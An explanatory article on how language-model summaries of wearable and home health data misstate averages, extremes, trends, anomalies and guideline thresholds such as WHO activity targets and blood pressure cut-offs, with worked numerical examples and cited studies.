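# Errors in Language-Model Summaries of Numerical Health Data: Averages, Trends, Anomalies and Guideline Thresholds

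## What narrating health data involves

Narrating health data means describing a series of measurements from one person's body in ordinary sentences. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do this for daily steps, active minutes, resting heart rate, sleep, blood pressure and glucose. A typical summary is a paragraph or a few bullet points, and might include the statement that the wearer slept an average of six and a half hours a night, a little less than last month, with one very short night on Thursday. Such statements describe numbers already in a file, so anyone with the file can check them.

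### The data and the people who read them

Most of the measurements come from devices that people wear or keep at home. *Large Language Models for Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Ferrara, 2024) groups the sensors by what they detect: heart rate and blood pressure monitors follow vital signs, accelerometers follow movement, and biochemical sensors pick up substances such as glucose. Software on the watch or phone usually condenses the signal before it reaches a language model, turning thousands of accelerations into one step count. The result is a table with a row for each day, and a year of four daily measures still fills 1,460 cells.

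Clinicians have little time for a table of that size. Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, showed 16 professionals in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling a year of synthetic patient data on activity, sedentary time, blood pressure and sleep. They reviewed some patients with charts alone and others with charts and language-model summaries. Fifteen of the 16 found the summaries valuable for coping with the volume of information. One, who sees patients for 20 minutes at a time, thought such help would improve care, and another was glad to stop "making a summary in my head". Many read the summary first and then checked it against the charts. However, the summaries did not significantly reduce participants' workload, which averaged 27.4 on a standard questionnaire without them and 24.5 with them.

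Patients' own data can also overwhelm them. Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD*, interviewed eight people aged 64 to 82 with cardiovascular disease after a week of diary-keeping. They liked quick daily overviews and found notices of unusual readings, such as a low heart rate, particularly useful. According to *GLOSS* (2025), earlier work by Strömel and colleagues found that people reflected more on their step counts when a written narrative accompanied the chart. In *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), 20 people wore a device for four days and used WhatsApp to ask a language model about their readings. Their rating of how well they understood their health data rose from 3.05 to 3.60 out of 5. Because they were rating their own understanding, the score could have risen just as much if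 some of the text had been wrong.

Intensive care researchers studied whether text leads to better decisions than charts before today's language models existed. Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2010), in *When a Graph is Poorer than 100 Words*, showed neonatal staff about 45 minutes of a former patient's physiological data as line graphs, text by expert staff or text by a computer program, and asked which actions they would take. The experts' text had an overall advantage, and the program's text did at least as well as the graphs. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* reports a similar result for one such program, BT-45, and attributes part of its shortfall against the experts to poor reporting of when things happened. A 2019 systematic review, *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, found that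 computerized summaries did not improve decisions compared with time-series charts. The case for machine-written text therefore rests mostly on saving time and helping readers who find charts hard, and much depends on how good the text is.

### Five kinds of statement

Nearly every factual claim in such a summary is one of five kinds, all of which can be shown with a short series of readings. Suppose a patient measures systolic blood pressure, the upper number in a blood pressure reading, every morning from Monday to Sunday and records 128, 131, 127, 133, 152, 129 and 131 millimetres of mercury. Over the previous four weeks, the middle half of the patient's readings lay between 127 and 133.

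| Kind of statement | A correct version | What code computes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The week's average was 133. | 931 divided by 7 |
| Extreme | The highest reading was 152, on Friday. | The maximum and its date |
| Trend | There was no clear rise or fall. | A fitted line and a test of its slope |
| Anomaly | Friday was far above the patient's usual level. | Distance from the personal baseline |
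| Comparison with a threshold | The average was below 135. | 133 set against the cut-off |

The last column gives the reference answer, which is the value or verdict that fixed code produces from the data. (European guidelines treat a home average of 135 or more as high.) Readers can check a summary's sentence against this answer. A summary that puts the week's average at 138, for example, is wrong because the code produces a different value. Advice has no reference answer. Two good doctors may disagree about recommending a walk after dinner, and no calculation will settle the matter.

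A trend is harder to identify than an average or an extreme, because a line through almost any week of readings will slope up or down. In the blood pressure week, the line climbs by about 1.1 a day, or more than six points from Monday to Sunday, but without Friday's reading it would climb by less than two points. A trend is a sustained rise or fall larger than day-to-day variation would explain, so the code needs a rule for telling the two apart. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) use a common rule in *AskWearables*, a system that answers questions about wearable data. Their code fits a straight line, divides the slope by its standard error (the amount by which the slope might vary through chance) and reports a trend only if the result, called *t*, is at least 2.5 in either direction. For the blood pressure week, *t* is about 0.6, so the code would report no trend.

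An anomaly is a reading, or a run of readings, that is abnormal against a fixed range or the person's own baseline. Kodathala and colleagues compute the personal baseline from the last 28 valid days on the same device, and require at least 14. They use the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. A value inside the middle half is usual. A value outside it is slightly, moderately or far from usual, depending on how many interquartile ranges it lies from the nearest edge, and "far" means more than 1.5. Friday's 152 is far from usual because it lies 19 points above the upper edge of a range six points wide, which is just over three ranges. The other six readings are usual.

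Code can produce such statements in bulk without a language model. *TimeCap* (Rosenblattl, Gurbanova and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to turn wearable records into sentences about means, maxima, minima, spikes and trends. Applied to 19 kinds of Apple health data from 2,081 people, the rules produced just over seven million captions, each traceable to a rule and a cut-off that others can inspect or change.

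The rules for identifying trends are a choice. Rosenblattl and colleagues slide windows of several lengths along the record and keep the stretches where a line fits well and the change is large enough. This can pick out a ten-day rise that a single line through two months would miss. Two sound programs can therefore give different reference answers for the same record, and whether a trend is wrong depends on the stated rule. In Kodathala and colleagues' evaluation, the reference answer to one trend question was based on the same rule as their system, and they reported a second, smaller estimate of the system's advantage that excluded that question. Averages seldom raise this difficulty once the readings to include are settled.

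### Four ways the data reach a model

Before a model can write about the week of blood pressure readings, someone has to decide what input to give it. That decision determines how much of the arithmetic the model has to do.

The simplest method is raw-number prompting. The seven readings go into the prompt, the text that the model receives, with an instruction such as "summarize this patient's week". The model then has to add the numbers, divide by seven, notice Friday's reading, judge whether the series is rising and compare the average with a cut-off recalled from training, while composing sentences. *PocketTSLM* (2026), which calls the method text serialization, notes that language models often struggle to reason over numbers in this form. Its advantage is that it needs no preparation. A patient who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot is doing raw-number prompting, unless the chatbot runs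 code on the file.

With precomputed statistics, ordinary code runs first and puts its results in the prompt: mean 133, lowest 127 on Wednesday, highest 152 on Friday, no trend, Friday far above baseline, one reading of seven at or above 135. The model only has to put these into words. It can still attach the 152 to the wrong day, or call a mean of 133 "high" when the code didn't flag it. The summary also depends on what the programmer thought to compute. If the code doesn't compute a baseline, the model has no flag for Friday to report.

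A third design draws the week as a line chart and gives the picture to a vision model, a language model that also accepts images. The Friday spike is then the most conspicuous thing in the input. Unless someone has drawn the average on the chart, the model has to estimate it by judging each point's height against the axis. With gridlines every 20 units, it is hard for anyone to tell 131 from 133 by eye.

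The last design lets the model request a calculation. In one form, the model writes a short program, runs it and reads the output. The Personal Health Insights Agent, a research system that appears often in this field, works this way. In the other form, the model chooses from functions that people have already written and tested. Kodathala and colleagues offer eight of these, including an average, a trend, a comparison with baseline and a count of days that meet a condition. A first model, which never sees the stored record, turns the user's question into a structured request that names the measure, the operation and the dates. Code computes the answer, and a second model receives a short packet of results to explain. For the blood pressure week, the packet would contain 133, and the arithmetic would be right. But the request can be wrong. If it names the working week instead of all seven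 days, the code will return 134.2.

The literature gives only a rough idea of how common each design is. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (Han, Beyan and colleagues, 2026) surveys 62 studies, and its table of systems shows the form of the prompt for 40 of them. Eighteen put numbers into the prompt as text, seven use plots or other images, and six use the model as an agent, which is the category closest to using code and tools. Some systems combine methods. PhysioLLM, which writes about Fitbit data, uses a statistical analysis tool and gives the model both numbers and a plot. Another method, used in seven systems, is to have a separately trained network convert the signal into vectors that the language model can take in alongside words. All seven handle heart or brain recordings, where the shape of the wave matters, rather than daily totals.

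Among the nine systems for health assessment, the group closest to the narration of daily data, seven put numbers in as text. The survey's label for this, "textualized numeric", covers both raw readings and computed features. One system under it feeds a model pairs of heart rates and step counts digit by digit, and another supplies features that software has extracted from heart and pulse signals. The table therefore doesn't show how often systems use raw numbers rather than precomputed statistics, which would be the most useful comparison for judging the accuracy of averages. Thirty-four of the 62 studies concern electrocardiograms and only eight use wearable sensor data, and Han and colleagues selected the studies from their own knowledge of the field, without a systematic search. The counts also cover only what researchers have built, and commercial products may differ considerably.

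### Where errors enter

A false sentence in a summary can start in the sensor, in the calculation or in the wording.

Ferrara lists malfunction, the wearer's movement and interference from the surroundings as causes of sensor error, and Han and colleagues add that consumer devices in daily life produce more movement artefacts and gaps than hospital equipment does. If the cuff was loose on Friday and the patient's true pressure was 131, a summary that reports 152 misleads its reader even though it narrates the record correctly. Narration error includes mistakes in calculation and wording, which a reference answer can expose, but not sensor error. A summary can therefore agree with every reference answer and still be wrong about the patient.

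Calculation errors include arithmetic mistakes and bad choices about which numbers to use. Such choices can cause errors even when the devices work perfectly. For example, someone who carries a phone and wears a watch has two step counts for the same walk, and a program that adds them will roughly double the day's total. To avoid this, Kodathala and colleagues use one device per measure per day. They also exclude days with too few hours of data from the baseline. Rosenblattl and colleagues drop heart rate entries of zero before averaging, since these would bias the mean.

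The last type of error is in the wording, when the figures are right but the text misdescribes them. For example, the code finds no trend, but the summary says blood pressure is "creeping up". This is easy to spot when the statistics are precomputed, because the correct figures are on record and can be compared with the text. When a model is prompted with raw numbers, it calculates and writes in one process, so a reader cannot tell whether an incorrect average of 138 came from faulty arithmetic or from writing down the wrong result.

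Whatever their cause, errors in these summaries take three forms, and each needs a different check. A misstatement gives the wrong value or verdict for something the data contain, such as an average of 138 when the true average is 133. A checker can catch it by recomputing the stated result from the data.

An omission is a fact in the data that the summary should have reported but did not. "Your average was 133, below the 135 cut-off" is true, but a doctor who reads only that will not learn about Friday. Checking the summary's sentences alone cannot reveal the omission. The checker must first decide which facts in the data the summary should include, then look for them in the text. Scores based on similarity to a reference text are a poor substitute because, as Han and colleagues point out, a report can score well while leaving out clinically important findings.

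A fabricated claim is a statement that nothing in the data supports. The patient measured only in the mornings, so if the summary adds that blood pressure was higher in the evenings, there is no correct evening figure to compare it with. Good tools reduce the need for invention but do not rule it out. Kodathala and colleagues ran 300 privacy tests in which their system withheld certain quantities from the model that wrote the answer. In one test, the model made up a figure for a withheld quantity.

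## How averages, extremes, trends and anomalies are misstated

A series short enough to check by hand shows how these errors arise. Suppose a watch records one person's resting heart rate, in beats per minute, on each of the first ten days of June:

58, 60, 57, 59, 61, 58, 60, 59, 61, 60

### Averages and totals

The average, or mean, of these readings is 593 divided by 10, or 59.3. A checker also needs a rule for how much rounding to accept. Kodathala and colleagues accepted a two-week average of resting heart rate if it was within 1.7% of the reference answer, which is about one beat per minute here. Under that rule, a summary could give the average as 60 but not as 61.

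Bigger errors can come from adding the wrong values or dividing by the wrong number. Suppose the wearer didn't wear the watch on 10 June. The nine remaining readings add up to 533 and average 59.2. If a program stores the missing day as zero, it divides the same sum by ten and gets 53.3. Many fit people have a resting heart rate in the low fifties, so the wrong average looks plausible.

Such zeros are easy to create. Android apps share health data through a store called Health Connect. A code sample in Google's guide *Read aggregated data* requests the lowest and highest heart rate in a period and substitutes zero if there are no data, despite a comment in the code that the result may be empty. Google's *Read raw data* does the same with step totals. A programmer who copies either sample and runs it once a day will get a zero for every day without data. A heart rate of zero is obviously wrong,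 but a step count of zero is believable, and neither can be seen once the values are averaged.

A different error occurs when a model adds overlapping records from two devices. Adding step counts gives a believable total, whereas adding heart rates would give a figure near 119, which few people would accept as a resting rate. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a person had taken 7,409 steps, and a phone had recorded some of the same walking as the watch. The model gpt-oss-120b added the two records and answered 11,405.

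With heart rate, the more likely error is mixing readings from different sources. If a second wristband reads four beats per minute higher than the watch every day, the average of all 20 readings is 61.3. Google explains that Health Connect removes duplicates only from activity and sleep data, and combines the data from all apps for everything else. According to Apple's *HKStatistics*, statistical queries on Apple devices similarly merge all sources unless the programmer asks for each one separately.

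Missing days distort totals more than averages, because every missing day makes a total smaller. Another person in the same tests had step counts for only four days of a week, adding up to 29,680. The correct answer for the week's total was "unknown", but Llama-3.3-70b answered 29,680, even though it had been told that the true total was unknown. Dividing this figure by seven gives 4,240 steps a day for a person who averaged 7,420 on the recorded days. The four-day average is a fair estimate for the week if the missing days were typical, but a poor one if the person took the watch off because they were ill in bed.

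### Highest and lowest readings

In the June series, the lowest reading is 57, on 3 June, and the highest is 61, on both 5 and 9 June. "Your heart rate peaked at 61 on 9 June" gives the correct value and a correct date, but because it omits the tie with 5 June, a reader will probably think the peak came late in the period.

A summary can also attach the right value to the wrong date. Apple's *statistics()* describes a function that returns one entry for each period with data and skips the empty ones, so consecutive entries may be far apart in time. Health Connect's lists have the same gaps. If the wearer had left the watch off on 2 June, and a program passed the remaining values to a model without their dates, the 57 would be second in the list. A model that counts from 1 June would place it on 2 June and put every later value a day early. Kodathala and colleagues saw Mistral-small-3.1 misalign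 dates even though they were in its input. The week had three missing days, and the model arrived at a total of 35,677 steps.

A summary can misstate both the value and the time of an extreme. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries* gives an example from remote patient monitoring, in which a model's summary put a patient's highest systolic pressure at 150, between 13:00 and 13:30.

*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) plots the patient's full record, which shows a peak of 188 at 14:36 and high readings until 17:55. A clinician using the summary to check whether exercise or a late dose of medicine had caused the spike would have looked at the wrong hour and thought the spike much milder than it was.

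Sometimes the extreme reading in a record is false. If a loose strap turned the 57 on 3 June into 41, the ten-day average would fall by only 1.6 beats, but 41 would become the lowest reading, and a summary might include congratulations on a record low. Apple warns that its watch may not give accurate readings if it is too loose. A program that discards impossible values would keep the 41, because some people do have resting heart rates that low. In *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate*, Quer, Gouda and colleagues (2020) found personal averages from 40 to 109 among 92,457 Fitbit users. They used only days on which people wore the device for at least 20 hours, which excludes days with few measurements but not days when the strap was loose throughout. The best reason to doubt the 41 is that this wearer's other readings all lie between 58 and 61.

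### Trends

The June readings do not support the summary "Your resting heart rate has been rising." The last reading is two beats above the first, but this comparison uses only two of the ten readings, and if the series began on 2 June, it would start and end at 60. The last five readings average 59.6 and the first five 59.0, but this difference of 0.6 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.9. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, llama-3.3-70b compared weekly averages in this way and reported a decline in a series that had no trend.

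A least-squares line uses every reading. It is the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the readings. The first step in calculating its slope is to multiply each day's difference from the middle of the period (5.5) by the difference between that day's reading and the mean (59.3).

| Date | Reading | Days from the middle | Beats from the mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
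| 1 June | 58 | −4.5 | −1.3 | 5.85 |
| 2 June | 60 | −3.5 | 0.7 | −2.45 |
| 3 June | 57 | −2.5 | −2.3 | 5.75 |
| 4 June | 59 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.45 |
| 5 June | 61 | −0.5 | 1.7 | −0.85 |
| 6 June | 58 | 0.5 | −1.3 | −0.65 |
| 7 June | 60 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| 8 June | 59 | 2.5 | −0.3 | −0.75 |
| 9 June | 61 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 5.95 |
| 10 June | 60 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.15 |

The products add up to 17.5, and the squared distances from the middle add up to 82.5. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of 0.21 beats a day.

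The next question is how easily day-to-day scatter could produce such a slope. The squared distances between the readings and the line add up to 12.39. Dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives a typical miss of 1.24 beats. (The 8 is the degrees of freedom, which is the ten readings minus the two quantities estimated from them, the line's height and slope.) Dividing 1.24 by the square root of 82.5 gives the slope's standard error, 0.137. Dividing the slope, 0.21, by 0.137 gives a *t* of about 1.5.

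With 8 degrees of freedom, *t* must reach 2.31 in either direction to pass the usual 5% test. If this person's heart rate had no underlying trend, scatter alone would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in six, so the data do not establish a trend. The test also assumes that each day's reading is independent of the last, but a poor night's sleep or a cold can raise several readings in a row. This makes chance slopes more common than the calculation implies, which is a reason to use a stricter cut-off.

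Calling the heart rate stable would be just as wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the slope of these ten readings runs from a fall of 0.10 beats per minute per day to a rise of 0.53, which would add about 16 beats per minute in a month. "Stable" means that any change is small, whereas "no trend shown" means only that the data are inconclusive. Supporting a claim of stability requires deciding what counts as small, say 0.1 beats per minute per day, and collecting enough readings to rule out anything larger. Four weeks of readings with the same scatter would narrow the uncertainty to about 0.06 either way, which might be enough.

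Kodathala and colleagues' code labels a series "steady" when its slope fails the test, so a short, noisy record can get the same label as a long, level one.

The choice of window matters as much as the test and can reverse the direction of a trend. *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power* found that heart rates at night were slightly higher at weekends than on weekdays, by about three beats per minute in the quarter of people with the largest rise. If someone's reading is 60 on all five weekday nights and 63 on both weekend nights, a line fitted from Monday to Sunday rises by 0.54 a day (*t* = 2.9), while one fitted from Saturday to Friday falls by the same amount (*t* = −2.9). Both trends pass the 5% test, which requires a *t* of 2.57 in either direction for seven readings, even though this person's heart rate follows the same pattern every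 week.

Longer windows can also mislead. Quer and colleagues found that average resting heart rate was about two beats per minute higher in early January than in late July, so a six-month review could show a rise or a fall depending on when it began. A summary can also cover a different period from the one requested. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests on real records, the question was about the last 28 days, when resting heart rate had gone up. The model that translated the question into a query chose a longer period. The result, "steady over 54 days", may be correct for that period but doesn't answer the question.

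A change of device can produce a convincing trend by itself, and a statistical test cannot distinguish that trend from a real change in heart rate. If the June wearer had switched on 6 June to a watch that reads two beats higher, the slope would be 0.52 a day and *t* would be 4.1.

### Anomalies

On 11 June the watch records 68. Whether this is an anomaly depends on the rule.

A fixed range is the same for everyone. If a program treats anything from 50 to 90 as normal, "all your readings were in the normal range" is a true sentence. The personal baseline leads to the opposite verdict. Half of the first ten readings are 59 or lower, and the middle value of that half, the lower quartile, is 58. The upper quartile is 60, so the interquartile range is 2. The new reading is 8 beats above the upper quartile, or four interquartile ranges, which puts it far above usual by Kodathala and colleagues'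 rule. (Their code would in fact give no verdict yet, since ten days are too few for its baseline.)

The two rules give different results because people differ from one another much more than they vary from day to day. Among Quer and colleagues' participants, personal averages had a mean of 65.5 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 7.7. A reading of 68 is ordinary in that group, about a third of a standard deviation above the mean. But the standard deviation of one person's daily readings averaged only about 3, and the June wearer's is 1.3. Measured against the wearer's own ten days, 68 is 6.5 standard deviations above average.

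Whether a summary that ignores the 68 has missed an anomaly depends on which of the two rules is used, so a checker has to state the rule before counting missed anomalies. Some cases are clear once the rule is set. One summary in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* described blood pressure as "within normal limits" on a day with a systolic reading of 177, when the benchmark's fixed rule treated anything above 140 as abnormal.

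Someone whose resting heart rate is usually 95 would fall outside the fixed range every day and would learn nothing new from daily warnings. A personal baseline can miss gradual change. If someone's heart rate rose by one beat per minute each week for several months, the 28-day baseline would rise too, and every reading might look normal or only slightly unusual. A summary that uses both rules and states which one each claim is based on would avoid the worst of these problems.

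Adding the 68 as the eleventh reading also raises the slope to 0.55 a day and *t* to 2.44, which passes the 5% test (the requirement is now 2.26) but not Kodathala and colleagues' cut-off of 2.5. One high reading at the end is enough to make "rising" defensible under a standard test. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a multiple-choice test built from 200 real people's records, guards against this by requiring many of its patterns to hold when any single day is removed. Without 11 June, *t* returns to 1.5, so the better description is one unusual day and no established trend.

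The opposite error is to report noise as an anomaly. Up to half of a person's baseline readings lie outside the middle half, so a summary that mentions every such reading will make ordinary days sound unusual. In the June series, the 57 and both 61s lie outside that range. A stricter rule still catches some noise. Lee and colleagues give the example of treating resting heart rate as raised when it is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the person's 28-day mean. If daily readings follow a bell curve, chance alone will produce about two such days a month. That does no harm in an exam question, but a person warned each time would soon stop reading the warnings.

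One remedy is to wait to see whether the change persists. Quer and colleagues counted an episode only when at least three consecutive heart rate readings within five days were more than two standard deviations above the average of the previous 20 readings. Their participants had a median of three episodes over a period of up to two years.

Another remedy is to require agreement between measures. Apple's Vitals app sets a typical range for each measure after the user has worn the watch to bed for seven days, and by default it sends a notification only when at least two overnight measures are outside their ranges. Suppose five measures each fall outside their range on 5% of nights, independently of one another. At least one will be out of range every four or five nights, but two or more will be out of range on only about one night in 44. The drawback of both remedies is that a single 68, with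 nothing else unusual, would go unreported.

Better rules cannot prevent every false alarm, because a model can also misread normal data. In four of Kodathala and colleagues' runs, the model received a week of sleep durations, all above six hours, and answered "yes" when asked whether any night was under six hours.

### What a reader could notice without the data

Readers can spot some errors from the summary alone. A lowest heart rate of zero is impossible, and an average of 62 cannot be right if the same summary gives the highest reading as 61. A doubled step count might look odd to someone who knows their usual total, but they could also attribute it to a busy day.

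Readers can check some claims against memory. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026), a study of sensor-based summaries that older adults shared with their families, one woman objected to a nap listed in her summary: "Monday I did NOT take a nap as I was at the doctor's." The sensors had probably picked up motion around that time, and the model had filled in a nap from her regular schedule. She caught the mistake because she knew where she had been, but her son, who received the summaries from a distance, could not have known until she told him. A clinician reading a patient's summary has much the same difficulty.

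A wearer can't easily check a summary of resting heart rate from memory, because hardly anyone can feel the difference between 53 and 59 beats per minute. The wearer would have no reason to question a false average of 53, or a reported rise that was only noise. If the summary left out the reading of 68, the wearer wouldn't know that anything was missing.

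## How guideline thresholds are misapplied

A guideline threshold is a cut-off that a health authority sets, such as 150 minutes of moderate activity a week. Comparing a figure with a threshold takes one subtraction, but there is more room for error in first choosing which minutes to count, over how many days, and whose threshold to use.

### The WHO activity guideline

Pakianathan and colleagues' summaries for cardiac professionals compared patients' activity with World Health Organization (WHO) recommendations, because professionals in their setting routinely refer to them. These recommendations differ between groups (WHO, 2020).

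| Group | Aerobic activity | Strength and balance |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–17 | An average of at least 60 minutes a day, moderate to vigorous | Vigorous activity, and activity that strengthens muscle and bone, on at least 3 days a week |
| Ages 18–64 | At least 150–300 moderate minutes a week, or 75–150 vigorous minutes, or an equivalent combination | Muscle strengthening on 2 or more days a week |
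| Ages 65 and over | As for other adults | As for other adults, plus balance and strength training on 3 or more days a week |

For adults, each vigorous minute counts as two moderate ones, because 75 vigorous minutes are equivalent to 150 moderate minutes. *World Health Organization 2020 guidelines on physical activity and sedentary behaviour* (Bull, Al-Ansari and colleagues, 2020) defines moderate activity as using three to just under six times the energy of sitting at rest, and vigorous activity as using six times or more. Slow walking uses less than three times, so it is light activity and doesn't count towards the target. For children, moderate and vigorous minutes count equally towards the daily average.

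WHO's 2020 physical activity guidelines replaced its 2010 recommendations, and two of the changes affect calculations. WHO stopped requiring aerobic activity to last at least ten minutes at a time to count, after studies with wearable devices linked activity of any duration to better health. It also changed the children's target from at least 60 minutes every day to an average of 60 minutes a day. A child who is active for 90, 30, 80, 40, 60, 75 and 45 minutes over a week averages 60 and meets the new target, but would have missed the old one on three days. Many web pages written before 2020 still give the old rules, and a model that recalls a threshold from training could repeat them.

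Some thresholds that readers might expect don't exist. WHO advises adults to limit sedentary time but gives no number of hours, because it found too little evidence to choose one. Its activity recommendations contain no step target, and Bull and colleagues explain that the guideline's scope did not include sleep as a behaviour. A summary that describes ten hours of sitting as "above the WHO limit" therefore contains a fabricated claim, even if the ten hours are correct. A summary that reports a missed WHO target of 10,000 steps does too.

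### One week of active minutes

Suppose an adult's watch records this week:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate minutes | 20 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 35 | 0 | 100 |
| Vigorous minutes | 0 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Moderate-equivalent minutes | 20 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 35 | 0 | 150 |

Counting each vigorous minute twice gives a total of 150, which is exactly the minimum. A model that simply adds the minutes would get 125 and wrongly find that the person falls short. A model that checks the first two rows separately makes the same mistake, since 100 is below 150 and 25 is below 75. A program that tests for more than 150 would also fail this person, because WHO recommends "at least" 150.

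Including light activity causes the opposite error. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used wearable records from 300 people with cancer, who did a median of 23.4 hours (about 1,400 minutes) of light activity a week. If a model added those minutes to the total, nearly everyone would seem to meet the guideline several times over.

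A model can also compare a daily figure with the weekly target. The week in the table averages 21.4 moderate-equivalent minutes a day. A summary might describe this as "an average of 21 minutes a day, well below the recommended 150", and a hurried reader might accept it. Dividing the target by seven makes the units match, but WHO sets no daily target for adults. A summary that does this might still report that the person met the target on three days out of seven, because only Tuesday, Wednesday and Saturday reach 21.4 minutes. Rounding can also lead a model to report wrongly that the person fell three minutes short, if it rounds the average to 21 and multiplies by seven to get 147.

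Sunday's zero may mean that the watch was not worn. In that case, the total of 150 is a lower bound, and the verdict is still "met". If Wednesday's data were missing too, the recorded total would be 125, and the right verdict would be "unknown", because 25 moderate minutes on either day would have been enough. In general, a summary can report that a minimum target was met despite missing days, but it should report "unknown" if the recorded total for an incomplete week falls short.

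Averaging over a longer period can hide weeks that fell short. Someone with weekly totals of 150, 60, 300 and 90 minutes averages 150 minutes, but reached the 150-minute target in only two of the four weeks. A summary that says "you met the guideline every week" would be wrong, even though "you averaged 150 minutes a week" is true. It is less clear whether "you met the guideline this month" is an error. WHO recommends activity "throughout the week", which favours judging each week separately. But Bull and colleagues describe the benefits in terms of average weekly volumes, which could mean that a very active week makes up for a quiet one. A summary can avoid the problem by giving both the average and the number of weeks that reached 150 minutes.

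Even a correct total of active minutes supports only part of the claim "you met the WHO guideline". The guideline also recommends that adults do strength work on two days a week, which a table of active minutes doesn't record. The data can support only the narrower claim "you reached WHO's aerobic minimum".

WHO suggests going beyond 300 minutes, the top of its range, for additional benefit, so a summary should not flag a total of 320 as a warning. Benefits also begin below 150 minutes, since WHO found no lower threshold for them, and the largest gains come at low activity levels. Someone who does 145 minutes is probably only slightly worse off than someone who does 150, even though a summary would classify only the second as meeting the guideline.

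### Blood pressure cut-offs

A blood pressure reading has an upper number, the systolic pressure, and a lower one, the diastolic pressure, which is the pressure between heartbeats. American guidelines call a reading normal if it is below 120 and below 80, and elevated if the upper number is 120–129 and the lower one is still below 80. Stage 1 hypertension begins when the upper number reaches 130 or the lower one reaches 80. Stage 2 begins at 140 or 90. Under these rules, 128/78 is elevated, but 128/84 is in the stage 1 range because of its lower number. A summary based only on the systolic pressure would label both readings elevated.

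The American cut-off for hypertension is 130/80, both at home and in a clinic. European guidelines and WHO set it at 140/90 when a clinician takes the reading. The European cut-off for home averages is lower, at 135/85, because people tend to have lower readings at home than in a clinic, where nerves can raise them.

| Average reading | American cut-off, 130/80 | European clinic cut-off, 140/90 | European home cut-off, 135/85 |
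|---|---|---|---|
| 128/78 | Below | Below | Below |
| 128/84 | High | Below | Below |
| 137/82 | High | Below | High |
| 142/78 | High | High | High |

An average of 137/82 is high under the European rules if the patient measured it at home, but below the cut-off if a nurse measured it in the clinic. Files of readings often omit the location. The choice of guideline also matters. In the earlier example, the patient's home average of 133 is in the American stage 1 range but below the European home cut-off, as long as the lower number is under 85. The statement "Your blood pressure is high" therefore can't be checked until someone chooses a guideline and establishes where the readings were taken.

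Doctors diagnose hypertension from repeated measurements, so one reading of 142/78 in an otherwise normal month does not justify "stage 2 hypertension" in a summary. A model that classifies a record by its highest reading will often make this mistake.

### Glucose ranges

Many people with diabetes wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that measures glucose under the skin every few minutes. Clinicians summarize its readings as the percentage of time in each of several ranges. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) lists the standard ranges. Glucose is in range from 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). Low readings have cut-offs at 70 and 54 mg/dL, and high readings at 180 and 250 mg/dL. For most adults with diabetes, the usual targets are more than 70% of the time in range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than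 25% above 180 mg/dL.

*If Only My CGM Could Speak* (Cui, Emami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about glucose records and flags a result when the sensor has data for less than 70% of the period. The number 70 can therefore be a glucose level, a target percentage or a minimum amount of data, and these are easy to mix up in a carelessly written summary.

Missing readings affect percentages differently from totals. Suppose the sensor covered 80% of a fortnight, and 72% of its readings were in range. The recorded 72% is above the 70% target, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 58%, if all the missing readings were out of range, to about 78%, if they were all in range.

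The coverage rule treats missing readings as similar to the others, which isn't always accurate. *A case study on using a large language model* (Healey, Tan and colleagues, 2025) included simulated records in which data were missing during long periods of high glucose. A clinician looking at the chart would have guessed that glucose stayed high throughout the gap, but GPT-4, the model tested, did not make that inference.

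The choice of days can also change a person's time in range. In an illustration by Cui and colleagues, it is 78% over the five days with enough sensor data and 86% over all seven recorded days. A summary should specify which days it uses, especially when the result is close to a target.

### How a prompt can cause the error

In their published prompt for the overall summary, Pakianathan and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo daily figures for active minutes, sedentary time, blood pressure and sleep. They told it to describe patterns, trends and extremes "relative to WHO guidelines", but included none of WHO's numbers, so the model had to supply any thresholds itself.

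For activity, the model therefore had to recall the 150-minute minimum, count each vigorous minute as two and group the days into weeks. WHO's activity guideline gives no number for adults' sedentary time or sleep. A model that tries to follow such an instruction for every column may invent a limit, or take one from another organization and attribute it to WHO. Pakianathan and colleagues also asked for no more than 200 characters, roughly 35 words, which leaves little room to explain what a comparison is based on.

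A separate prompt for activity alone contained light, moderate and vigorous minutes and another request for a comparison with WHO guidelines. It did not include an explanation that light minutes don't count. The prompt also limited the model to observations from the data provided, which did not include the guideline, so the model could not fully follow both instructions.

The study's blood pressure prompt gave cut-offs for American-style categories in a compressed form, listing stage 1 hypertension as "130-139/80-89". The slash doesn't show whether one number in the range is enough or both must be. If both must be, 128/84 has no category, because its lower number is too high for "elevated" and its upper number is too low for stage 1. Applying the right rule therefore depended on the model's training or on chance.

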